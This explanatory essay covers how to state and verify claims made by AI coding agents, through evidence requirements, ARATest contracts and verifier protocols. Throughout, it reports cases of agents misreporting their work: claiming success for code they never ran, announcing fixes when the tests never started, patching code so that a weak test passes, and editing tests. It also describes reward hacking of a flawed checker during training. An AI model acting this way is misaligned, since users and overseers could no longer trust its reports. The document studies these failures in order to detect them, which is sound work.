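# Checkable claims: evidence requirements, failure consequences and tests the generator cannot rewrite

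## What a checkable claim is and why the generator's word is not enough

A checkable claim is a statement about a piece of work that a specific observation could show to be false, together with a way to make that observation without relying on whoever did the work. Scientists and software engineers have long had versions of this idea. It matters for AI largely because of coding agents, which are programs built around a language model that edit files, run commands and work through long tasks with little supervision. An agent ends its work with a written report, and the person who requested the work often reads little else.

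Suppose the agent reports that "all tests pass". A software test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and compares what happens with what should happen. The claim is false if the agent never ran the tests. It can also be true without showing that the job is done, which is what most readers will take it to mean. This happens if the agent changed the tests until they passed, or if the tests have nothing to do with what the reader asked for.

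Besides inventing test results, an agent can claim success for a version it never ran, or after a run that failed before reaching the tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent whose edit to Django, a web framework, broke a function that the test runner needed to start. Neither of the two requested test suites ran, but the agent announced a fix anyway.

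*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists edits to the tests, or to the program that runs them, among the shortcuts the team monitors when it trains coding agents. Editing a test can be legitimate, since a requested change in behaviour can make an old test wrong. But a reader can't tell from "all tests pass" whether an edit was legitimate or a shortcut.

Tests that someone ran properly and didn't alter can still fail to check what the user wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user had wanted the changes in an existing pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting approval. The agent had uploaded them to a different copy of the repository, so the pull request still lacked them.

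In a subtler case from Gao, the `flush` operation on a Django output object was supposed to send any waiting text onwards at once, but didn't. The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text, and then checked whether the underlying stream had flushed at any point. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B patched the *write* operation so that every write flushed, and left `flush` itself ineffective. The patch passed this test, but failed when Gao erased the earlier events just before the `flush` call so that only the call itself could count.

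Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and compared each with the agent's own records. In 162 of the reports (37%), the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim, though an unsupported claim may still be true. They also studied 339 claims that agents had conceded after a user objected, and 69% of those overstated what the work had achieved. Resolving such a dispute took an average of 4.3 further user messages. This second sample includes only errors that users noticed, so we can infer little from it about the errors they missed.

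All nine unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's reports of unfinished work are more credible than its reports of success, and that checking should focus mostly on the latter.

An agent's report can be false even when the agent isn't lying. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and stated that the tables would now exist in time. But the set-up routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had misunderstood its own code, so its report repeated the mistake. Even a sincere report from whoever did the work is not enough, and the basic reason seems to be that the work and the report come from the same source, so one mistake can affect both.

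### The terms

The *generator* is the model, agent or person that produces the work and makes claims about it. The *verifier* is the program, model, person or combination of these that decides whether to accept a claim.

A *claim* is one statement that can be true or false by itself, with its scope stated. In the pull-request case, "Done" combined at least three claims: that the 225 tests passed, that a merged version existed, and that the pull request contained it. The first two were true, but the third was false. A verifier that has to accept or reject "Done" as a whole will either accept the failed delivery or reject the sound work along with it.

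An *evidence requirement* states what evidence must be shown, and from what source, before anyone may accept the claim. The evidence will often come from the *record*, a log of what the generator did, kept where the generator cannot change it. An *executable test* is a check carried out by a program, which returns an answer without anyone's judgment.

The outcome of a check is its *verdict*: the claim holds, the claim is violated, or the check is inconclusive because it could not decide. People tend to forget the last one. Gao's broken Django run was inconclusive because the test never started, so it neither passed nor failed. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives an exact rule for claims about every case in some set: the claim is violated if any case fails, holds if every case passes, and is inconclusive if no case fails but at least one is undecided. The paper attaches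 a *witness* to each violation, which is the input or observation that shows the claim to be wrong, saved so that others can repeat the check.

A *failure consequence* is what happens to the claim, the work or its author if the check fails. Someone has to decide on this consequence before running the check.

Verifiers make mistakes too. They can accept a wrong claim (a *false pass*), as with the `flush` patch, or reject a right one (a *false fail*). Research papers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives, respectively. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives a simple example of a false fail, in which a program that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". The false-pass rate is the share of *wrong* claims that the verifier accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share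 of *right* claims that it rejects.

A verifier's error rates alone don't show how far to trust a pass, because that also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a verifier has a false-pass rate and a false-fail rate of 10% each. If half of the claims it receives are right, one in ten of the claims it accepts is wrong. If only one claim in ten is right, then of every hundred claims it receives, it accepts nine right ones and nine wrong ones, so half of the claims it accepts are wrong.

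### The four-part form

A complete specification of a check has four parts. As a blank form:

| Part | What to fill in |
|---|---|
| Claim | One statement, with its scope: which version of the work, which cases, under which conditions |
| Evidence | What must be shown, and the place it must come from |
| Test | The procedure that turns the evidence into a verdict, who or what runs it, and which results count as "holds", "violated" and "inconclusive" |
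| Consequence | What happens on "violated", and what happens on "inconclusive" |

For the pull request, the claim could be that it now contains the merged version and has no conflicts. The evidence would be the state of the pull request on the hosting service, which the agent's report cannot alter. The test would compare the identifier of the newest version there with that of the merged version, and check whether the service detects conflicts. If the test failed, the task would stay open. Filling this in takes a couple of minutes, and it would have caught the error that 225 passing tests missed, because none of those tests checked where the work had gone.

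### Where the parts come from

The demand that a claim be able to fail goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German, 1959 in English) that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. He held that no number of agreeing observations proves a general law, but one reproducible contrary observation refutes it. Claessen and Hughes's *QuickCheck* (2000) applies much the same asymmetry to programs. The programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, and the tool tries it on a hundred random ones. Given the mistaken rule that reversing two joined lists equals joining the two reversed lists in the same order, QuickCheck might report "Falsifiable, after 1 tests" and print the lists [2] and [-2, 1], which anyone can work through by hand. This method, now known as property-based testing, supplies the form's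 test and its witness. Claessen and Hughes also found that a pass can be weak evidence. A property about inserting an item into a sorted list passed all hundred trials, but the list was empty in 43 of them.

The evidence part of a checkable claim has a forerunner in certifying algorithms. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes these as algorithms that deliver a certificate, an easily checked proof, with each answer. Suppose a user wants to know whether one can colour the points of a network with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns a colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of links, which no one can colour in that way, if the answer is no. A short, separate program can check either certificate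 against the network. A bad certificate fails this check, so the user doesn't need to trust the program that produced it. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms in 2010, but for many problems nobody had found one. Most of what a coding agent hands over can't be checked this way. A line of text reading "225 passed" looks the same whether or not anything ran, so the user can rely on it only if it comes from a source they can trust.

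### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

People used to deal with doubtful reports by reading the work itself, but that is getting harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. By April 2026, monthly pull requests were 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap.

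The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is decent evidence against a collapse in quality. But the unread code could still have had defects, because people don't undo a change over a defect they haven't noticed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public code from 224 organisations, pull requests with traceable AI use got less human review than others, by a median of 8 percentage points. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The share with human review fell more steeply among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Developers quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) attribute shallow and skipped reviews to fatigue, pressure to produce, and the number and size of the changes. One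 company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

Agents are also doing more of the work in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. He, Liu and Chen argue that agents now produce research claims faster than researchers can check them, and that a claim stated only in prose provides no test to determine what would count against it.

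The other reason for urgency is that the same checks are now used to train the models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model attempts a task several times, a program checks each attempt against a known answer or a set of tests, and the attempts that pass are rewarded. Training then makes similar attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the model DeepSeek-R1 popularized the method.

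A false pass in ordinary use lets through one piece of bad work, but in training it can teach the model to produce more. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with arithmetic tasks and a checker deliberately flawed so that the word "python" triggered a false pass. The model's rate of correct first answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a flaw of this kind worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Random errors in the checker mostly just slowed learning, although some models collapsed under heavy noise. Whether the generator can cause a checker's errors may therefore matter more than how often they occur.

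## Stating a claim so that a test can refute it

Suppose a coding agent reports that "the new cache makes search faster without changing the results". No measurement could refute this claim as it stands, because the agent hasn't said which searches it means, what they are faster than, or how big a difference counts. An agent that had timed one query twice could write the same sentence in good faith.

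Testing the report requires splitting it into single statements that can each be understood alone, then specifying the scope, the quantities compared, the unit of observation, the comparison and the tolerance. Any of these choices can change the verdict, so it's important to make them before looking at the evidence.

### From a sentence to single claims

The cache sentence contains one claim about speed and another about results, and either could be true without the other. Researchers who fact-check text written by language models have automated this splitting. A model extracts simple claims from the text, and a verifier looks for evidence on each.

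Two papers differ on how far to split a claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) puts *atomicity* first among its criteria, which means a claim may contain at most one assertion that someone could verify independently. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, leave atomicity out of their criteria because the splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, but the California claim can be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

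A claim that is split too far can also lose part of its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. A system that reduces everything to subject, relation and object keeps only the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, and drops the year and the exclusion. But if all the qualifiers stay in a single claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even if the rest is right. *TriQua* therefore attaches the qualifiers to a core statement as separate items, so that a verifier can mark exactly which part is wrong.

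On short claims with the evidence supplied, this splitting method did better overall than two others, but not splitting at all did better still. The unsplit claims scored 86.2% against 85.9% with one model and 87.6% against 83.5% with another, on a measure that combines missed and mistaken verdicts. It seems sensible to split a sentence only where its parts could deserve different verdicts.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extracted claims by entailment, coverage and decontextualization. Entailment means that if the source sentence is true, the extracted claim must be true. Coverage means that the claims include everything verifiable in the sentence and leave out the rest. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extraction keeps the numbers of stars and stripes and drops "iconic". The claim that the flag has "numerous stars and stripes" is entailed by the sentence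 but omits both numbers.

*Decontextualization* means that a claim keeps its meaning when read alone. Suppose a source reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is just "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier may find Smith opposing healthcare regulation and reject the claim, even though the source was accurate. A vague phrase can be harmless if the rest of the claim makes clear what it refers to. For example, a claim may mention only "the court", but if it adds that this court halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency, only one court fits.

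To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote the fullest version of each claim, searched for evidence on both the short and full versions, and compared the verdicts. Their extractor, Claimify, ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its claims followed from the source 99% of the time, but for about 12% of them the short and full versions got different verdicts. For another 7 to 8%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. Three rival methods did slightly worse. Newer models may do better. In Liu and colleagues' tests, model judges rated 91% to 99% of the claims as self-contained, but they assessed only the wording, not whether missing context changed a verdict.

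Claimify also resolves ambiguities before it splits a sentence into claims. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made both advances, or that each made one. If the context doesn't show which meaning is right, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, which happened for at most 5.4% of sentences. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise allows the answer "Cannot be decontextualized". When the sentence comes from an agent's report, the verifier can ask the agent which meaning it intended.

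### Fixing what the claim compares

A claim can be readable and still lack a scope. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, so Claimify may accept it, but nobody can check it without knowing the period.

Research on AI often omits the scope of its claims. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news article then reports that "AI" fails at it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for a similar fault, writing summaries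 that omit the details limiting a study's conclusions.

Words like "all" and "no" also stretch a claim's scope. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no usable signals existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

Often the solution is to narrow the claim to what someone actually tested. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary paper about network traffic. The paper can keep its claim that a method reduces delays under bursty traffic, with a note that the tests used only synthetic traffic. The claim that the method generalises to real 5G networks is marked "unsupported" because the reviewers find no test of it on a real network.

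A claim has to be as exact about its quantities as about its scope. It has to name the metric, the method measured, the way of averaging and the conditions, so that a test can expose a real value taken from the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared 256 numbers in papers written by AI agents with the agents' own files. Of the 53 numbers that lacked support, 47 were real values taken from the wrong place. Agents presented a standard deviation as an average error, credited a new method with the baseline's score, and gave the result of one run as the mean of three. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

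The averaging matters because it determines the *unit of observation*, or what counts as one case. *From Prose to Properties*, which supplied the verdict rule in the previous section, tested a claim about MMD-FUSE, a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. The claim's test required the mean rejection rate (how often MMD-FUSE concludes that the samples differ) to lie between 0.13 and 0.23 over several random seeds, the numbers that start off a program's random choices. One seed gave 0.235, outside the band, but the mean was 0.2075, so the claim holds for the mean but would fail if every seed had to fall within the band.

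The comparison needs the same care. "Better on every dataset" is a stronger claim than "better on at least three", and "better than every baseline" is stronger than "better than the baseline we chose".

The final element is the tolerance, which ARATest, the testing library in *From Prose to Properties*, takes from the printed numbers. It calls a comparison undecided if the two figures differ by less than half a unit in the last printed place, using the less precise figure if their precision differs. With two decimals this threshold is 0.005, so 84.75 is clearly below 84.77, but the order of two figures that both print as 84.75 is unknown. The test only checks whether rounding could hide the answer, not whether the difference is statistically significant.

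A wider tolerance can hide real errors. He and colleagues planted errors in 24 copies of published tables and varied the tolerance. The library caught all 24 at a tolerance of 0.005, 12 at 0.01, and six at 0.02 and above. No tolerance produced a false alarm on the unaltered tables, so the narrow one had no downside in this small trial.

The speed claim for the cache might now read, "On the 500 queries in the saved log, the median response time over ten runs on the same machine is at least 20% lower with the cache than without it." The claim about results might read, "For each of those 500 queries, search returns the same items in the same order with and without the cache." One slow query doesn't refute the speed claim, because that claim is about the whole set of runs, but one changed list refutes the results claim, which applies to each query.

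### The ARATest contract

ARATest turns these choices into a contract with three parts:

- *P*, the domain predicate, determines which cases may test the claim. *P(x)* is true if case *x* is in scope.
- *O*, the observation map, picks out the quantities that the claim is about from the evidence for a case.
- *Q*, the relation, is the comparison that these quantities must satisfy. It includes the tolerance and the number of cases that have to pass.

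The claim then amounts to one obligation:

> for all *x* with *P(x)*: *Q(x, O(evidence for x))*

For the claim about the cache's results, a case is one query. *P* selects the 500 queries in the log, *O* picks out the two lists of results, and *Q* requires the lists to be identical. The test is the same whether the evidence is a stored record or a fresh run, as long as *P*, *O* and *Q* keep their meaning.

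Each case comes out as true, false or undecided. Let *X* be the set of cases checked, *T* the cases that came out true, and *F* those that came out false. The verdict follows from these sets:

| Verdict | Every case must satisfy the relation | At least *k* cases must satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | *F* contains at least one case | Fewer than *k* cases lie outside *F* |
| Holds | *T* contains every case in *X* | *T* contains at least *k* cases |
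| Inconclusive | *F* is empty, but some case is undecided | Neither of the above |

Suppose someone claims that a method wins on at least three of five datasets, and the recorded results are two wins, two losses and one too close to call. The verdict is inconclusive because the last dataset could still be a win. If it is a loss, the claim is violated. For a count like this, *X* must include every case in scope, since a missing case could be the deciding win.

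ARATest gives no verdict if the evidence for a required case is missing, so "inconclusive" always means that someone examined the evidence and could not tell whether the claim holds. *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing papers, also has an "Unverified" status for claims, alongside Supported, Flawed and Questioned.

A language model may fill in the contract by picking one of the library's templates, such as "A exceeds B on every named dataset", and entering the quantities, scope and tolerance. ARATest calls the result a *declaration*. Ordinary code then computes the verdict, so the same declaration and evidence always give the same verdict. However, the declaration may test an easier claim than the original, and computing the verdict correctly would not reveal this. He et al. therefore had a separate model compare each declaration with the original claim before running any check.

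### How the scope decides the verdict

*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to predict how well an image classifier will do on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The usual predictor is the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The paper's predictor is how bad the classifier's mistakes on ImageNet are. It measures this with *LCA distance* (for "lowest common ancestor"), which uses a hierarchy of concepts to count mistaking a cat for a dog as a smaller error than mistaking it for a car.

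They calculated both predictors for 75 classifiers and correlated them with accuracy on five other datasets. Each correlation appears without its sign, so 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. The last column subtracts the second correlation from the first:

| Dataset | Correlation with LCA distance | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.903 | 0.275 | +0.628 |
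| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | +0.743 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | +0.745 |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | +0.434 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.980 | −0.398 |

He and colleagues tested the claim that LCA distance is the stronger predictor on the first four datasets. *P* limits the test to those four, *O* selects the two correlations for each dataset, and *Q* requires the correlation for LCA distance to be greater. All four datasets meet this requirement, so the claim holds.

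On ImageNet-v2 the order reverses, by 0.398. ARATest checks cases outside a claim's scope only after every case in scope has passed, and how it classifies them depends on the claim's wording. Here the claim lists its four datasets, so the library reports a "documented boundary" and the verdict stands. If the claim were about shifted datasets in general, the same result would make it an overclaim, which ARATest counts as a fault. If the claim named ImageNet-v2 among its datasets, the result would violate it directly. If the wording left unclear whether ImageNet-v2 belonged, the test would be inconclusive.

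A tester's conclusion can depend on which sentence of a paper they start from. In their abstract, Shi and colleagues report a strong correlation after testing on five shifted datasets, and mention no exception. In the body of the paper, they make an exception for ImageNet-v2 because, they say, it looks too much like ImageNet. A tester who read only the abstract might accuse them of hiding an exception they had disclosed.

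On the other hand, leaving out awkward cases is the easiest way to rescue a false claim. Shi and colleagues give a plausible reason for their exclusion, but they write that their experiments suggested it, so they probably didn't decide on it in advance. He and colleagues admit that an author could omit the hard cases from a declaration and that a reviewer might not notice.

### Replaying a violation

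When a claim about every case fails, the witness consists of the failing cases and their observations. Anyone who has the witness can reproduce the violation without the rest of the evidence, because fixed code computes each case's outcome from that case's observations alone. Adding more cases cannot undo the violation, since the failing cases remain in the larger set.

A pass has no such protection, because the next case may fail. That is Popper's asymmetry again, and it's why ARATest never marks a claim as proven. (For a claim about a count, the witness has to include every case, because no single failure settles it. To replay an overclaim, one also needs all the cases in scope.)

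A witness needs to contain very little, as one of the violations shows. The APT paper, which presents a method for shrinking and fine-tuning language models, states that APT trains the model RoBERTa 8.4 times faster than a rival method does. But its table gives training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1. Allowing for rounding, their ratio lies between 8.660 and 8.662, outside the 8.35 to 8.45 range that rounds to 8.4. After saving these numbers with the declaration and moving the rest of the evidence elsewhere, He and colleagues got the same verdict from the saved record alone.

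But replay can't show that the observations were right. Another test found a violation in a paper on SEMA, a method for teaching classifiers new classes over time, and the violation replayed perfectly. It arose because an AI tool had swapped two column headings when converting the paper into structured data. With the headings corrected, the claim held in all 42 comparisons.

A pass is stronger evidence when the test covers more cases. ARATest can send an agent to rerun a paper's released code with new random seeds, reordered data or different settings. Of six such tests on two papers, four held and two were inconclusive. One of the inconclusive tests involved a setting whose value in the MMD-FUSE paper differed from the one in its released code. Using the paper's value lowered the rejection rate by 0.0415, with an uncertainty range from 0.0301 to 0.0528. The test was inconclusive because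 that range includes 0.05, the largest change it allowed. Still, nobody could have found the discrepancy by checking only the published results.

A fresh run can fail because an agent botched the experiment, so He and colleagues treat such a failure as a lead to follow up, not as a refutation. They also require control runs with a known outcome. In the MMD-FUSE tests, for example, shuffling the labels that separate the two samples must lower the rejection rate. Without such a control, a run in which the agent ignored its instructions and changed nothing could pass.

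### How many claims the method reached

He and colleagues tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 research packages, which link each claim to its evidence and come mostly from machine-learning papers. For 54 of the claims (22%), a reviewing model accepted the declaration as faithful and the library found all the reported evidence it needed. ARATest decided 40 of these, of which 32 held and eight were violated.

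The other 14 were inconclusive, half of them because of rounding. One paper, for example, reports a gain of 21.8 points, from 79.1 minus 57.3. Each of those two figures could be off by up to 0.05, so the difference could be off by up to 0.1, twice the rounding error allowed by a figure stated as 21.8.

Only two of the eight violations were clear numerical errors in published papers. One was APT's speedup. The other was in a paper on choosing among a language model's answers, which reports average gains of 3.14 and 0.97 points where its table gives 2.44 and 0.91. Both papers' authors confirmed the errors. Two more violations were smaller mismatches in the source material. The remaining four came from the conversion into packages, which had swapped the SEMA columns, turned two hedged claims into strict ones, and presented its own analysis as a claim from the paper. Since half of the violations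 were not evidence of mistakes by the original authors, it's reasonable for ARATest to report a violation as a warning and let the user decide whether the claim is at fault.

Most of the 189 remaining claims were unsuitable for this kind of test. He and colleagues assigned 123 to other methods of verification, such as proofs for theorems. Another 49 were too unclear, 16 lacked usable evidence, and one needed an experiment that nobody had run. Better templates would help with some of the 189, such as claims about correlations or growth rates. With only its basic templates, the library could bind just 17 claims.

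The agent also had trouble translating claims into declarations. With those basic templates, it produced 24 declarations, and the reviewing model accepted only 18 as faithful. Five of the other six had changed the claim, for example by replacing a stated ratio with "greater than".

The 22% is probably optimistic, because He and colleagues designed the templates on the same 243 claims. They don't present it as an estimate for new papers. Models did all the reviewing, and the only human check on any finding was confirmation by the two papers' authors.

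Once a claim has a faithful declaration, the checking itself looks very reliable. He et al. planted 553 errors in the tables of two papers, and each error made a true comparison false. ARATest found all 553 and raised no false alarms on 19 correct controls. The model gpt-6-luna, acting as a judge with the same evidence, found 342 errors without a calculator and 319 with one.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because a judge scored only if it pointed to the planted error. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator rejected the claim because of some other defect. Its overall verdict was right on 458 of 504 distinct inputs, while ARATest was right on all 504. That comparison is also weak evidence, because 485 of the inputs were violations, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 96%. ARATest's perfect score is less surprising given that *P*, *O* and *Q* were already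 fixed, and it only had to compare pairs of numbers and count the results.

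## Setting the evidence each claim must have

Even a well-stated claim doesn't specify what counts as evidence for it. Suppose a customer-service agent reports that it has cancelled a booking. A record that the agent called the cancellation tool is better evidence than its report, but the call could have failed or cancelled the wrong booking. The airline's database shows whether the booking still exists, so a verifier that can read it has no good reason to rely on weaker evidence.

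But suppose the airline also requires the agent to get the customer's consent before cancelling. A cancelled booking looks the same in the database with or without consent, so only the record can show whether the agent got it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, makes this a general rule. Its verifiers check whatever they can by comparing the state before and after the run, and use the record only for what the state cannot show. If neither can show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier must list it as unchecked and may not invent a substitute test.

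### Basis and severity

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, apply this idea to each condition separately. Their system checks the finished work of AI agents by giving each claim a set of *obligations*. An obligation has three parts:

- a condition that someone can check
- a *basis*, which is the weakest kind of evidence that may settle the condition. It is either the record of the agent's actions or the delivered state, meaning the files and data as the agent left them. The delivered state ranks higher.
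- a *severity*, "must" or "should", which says whether the task makes acceptance depend on the condition

For the booking, the obligations might look like this:

| Condition | Minimum basis | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The database lists the right booking as cancelled | Delivered state | Must |
| No other booking changed | Delivered state | Must |
| The customer consented before the agent cancelled | Record | Must |
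| The agent's final message mentions the refund date | Record | Should |

If an obligation requires evidence from the delivered state, evidence from the record can neither satisfy nor refute it. A log entry reading "cancelled" doesn't prove that the cancellation went through, and an error message in the log doesn't prove that it failed.

### From a finished run to a verdict

An ordinary program calls six language-model roles in order. The models propose what to check, run the checks and review the results, but only the program can compute verdicts.

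In one of Sun and colleagues' test tasks, an agent had to use a specified version of a software package to rank the documents in a file by their similarity to a query, then write the fifth-ranked document to a result file.

The *extractor* first turns the run into a graph of claims. Each tool call automatically becomes a claim, linked to its entry in the record by a digest (a short code computed from the entry's contents). The extractor adds the statements on which the agent's argument relies, such as "line 14 is the fifth most similar document", and a final claim about the delivered result. Links show which claims depend on which others. All this happens before any check, so the extractor can't reword or drop a claim because the evidence turned out badly.

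The *compiler* then writes the obligations. A claim about a tool call has only one obligation, that its digest must match the record. For a step in the agent's argument, the compiler may read the record and the files. For the final claim, it may read only the task and a description of the environment before the run.

This restriction stops the agent from narrowing its own goal. An agent that has passed the supplied tests may describe the task as passing those tests, and a compiler that read this description could adopt it. In the pull-request case from the first section, the agent's report of 225 passing tests gave the reader a reason to check the tests, whereas someone who had read only the user's request would have asked what the pull request contained.

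Zhang and colleagues go further by writing the whole verifier before any attempt exists. On four benchmarks, their verifiers agreed better with official verdicts than those written by seven general-purpose coding agents using the same underlying model. On Terminal-Bench, which they had not used to design the system, agreement was 0.47, against 0.39 for the best of the coding agents, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores show that writing acceptance criteria without seeing the attempts is still hard. Every system worked under that restriction, so the comparison doesn't measure the restriction's value.

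A task's text rarely contains all its requirements. The airline's consent rule would probably be in a policy document, and a compiler that reads only "cancel my booking" would miss it. *Veritas* therefore includes a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, and the model searches it for the ones that apply.

The next role in Sun and colleagues' system, the *critic*, checks each list of obligations for two kinds of flaw. It looks for a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is false, which would mean a condition is missing. It also looks for one in which the claim is true but a condition fails, which would mean that condition is too strict. In the ranking task, "the result file contains one line from the data file" would not be enough on its own, because it would hold even for the wrong line. "The log prints the package version" would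 be too strict, because it would fail a correct run that used the right version without printing it. Each time the critic finds such a situation, the compiler can repair the list. The critic had up to four rounds in the experiments. If an objection still stands at the end, the claim stays unverified.

Three more roles handle each surviving obligation. The first proposes a procedure, such as a test, a calculation or a file inspection. The second runs it, and the third reviews whether the procedure was adequate and the second role followed it faithfully. The outcome is "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" (nobody can check the condition in the captured environment) or "failed" (the check or its review did not finish). Each outcome comes with a witness that others can replay.

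Evidence is admissible only if its basis is at least as strong as the obligation's minimum. To refute a condition, it must also be *conclusive*, meaning that it comes from a procedure that decides the condition exactly as written. *Limited* evidence comes from a documented reading of the code, or from testing a narrower statement and listing the assumptions that connect it to the condition. It can support a condition but never refute it, because one of the assumptions might be wrong instead. The program counts any inadmissible result as a failed check.

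The program then combines the outcomes for each claim, using the first row that applies:

| Verdict on the claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| Refuted | A check refuted at least one "must" condition |
| Verified | The claim has at least one obligation, and every condition holds |
| Partial | Every condition either holds or is unavailable, and at least one is unavailable |
| Unverified | Anything else, including any failed check |

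A violated "should" condition counts as unavailable, so it can't refute the claim, but it keeps the claim from being fully verified. In the first section's terms, "partial" and "unverified" are both inconclusive.

A failed or missing check never counts as a pass. If it did, an agent could succeed by breaking the check, as the agent whose edit stopped Django's test runner from starting would have done by mistake.

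Claims also depend on each other. A check on one step of an argument usually takes the earlier steps for granted, so its result is conditional on them. Sun and colleagues therefore give each intermediate claim *c* the weakest verdict found among its own checks and the claims it rests on:

> verdict(*c*) = min(own verdict of *c*, verdicts of all claims that *c* rests on)

The statuses, from weakest to strongest, are refuted, unverified, partial and verified. If an agent correctly calculates an average from a table, but nobody could confirm that the table was complete, the claim about the average is not verified even though the arithmetic is.

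This rule gives only an upper limit on a claim's strength. If a claim depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, but taking the minimum rates the claim at 95%.

The weakest-link rule doesn't apply to the final claim. Its obligations come from the task, not from the agent's argument, so a bad explanation doesn't invalidate a good result. If all the evidence for the final claim comes from the record, its verdict drops to "unverified". If at least some comes from the delivered state but any of it is limited, the verdict is "supported", one step below "verified".

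### What the protocol achieved

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among finished runs. They took 445 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, with five runs for each of 89 tasks. The choice could affect the result on only 36 tasks, where some runs had passed the official tests and others had failed.

Agent-as-a-Verifier was compared with *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which has a model score pairs of runs and picks the run with the best overall score. Both used gpt-5.6-luna. The score-based method ranked a passing run first for 24 of the 36 tasks, and Agent-as-a-Verifier did so for 30. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided the ranking.

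The advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The best published version of the score-based method, which uses a different model, reached about 28 of the 36. Sun and colleagues also count a task as solved if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, which favours a method with only a few grades. Their verifier could inspect the reconstructed final environment, while the score-based one read only the transcript. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that access from the effects of the claim graph, the critic or the rules for evidence.

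They also let an agent use the verifier while it worked, submitting claims and receiving any counterexamples. On the first two benchmarks below, if the agent tried to stop without a certificate, the system sent it back to work, up to three times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier | Only with the verifier | Only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
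| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (triggering known software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

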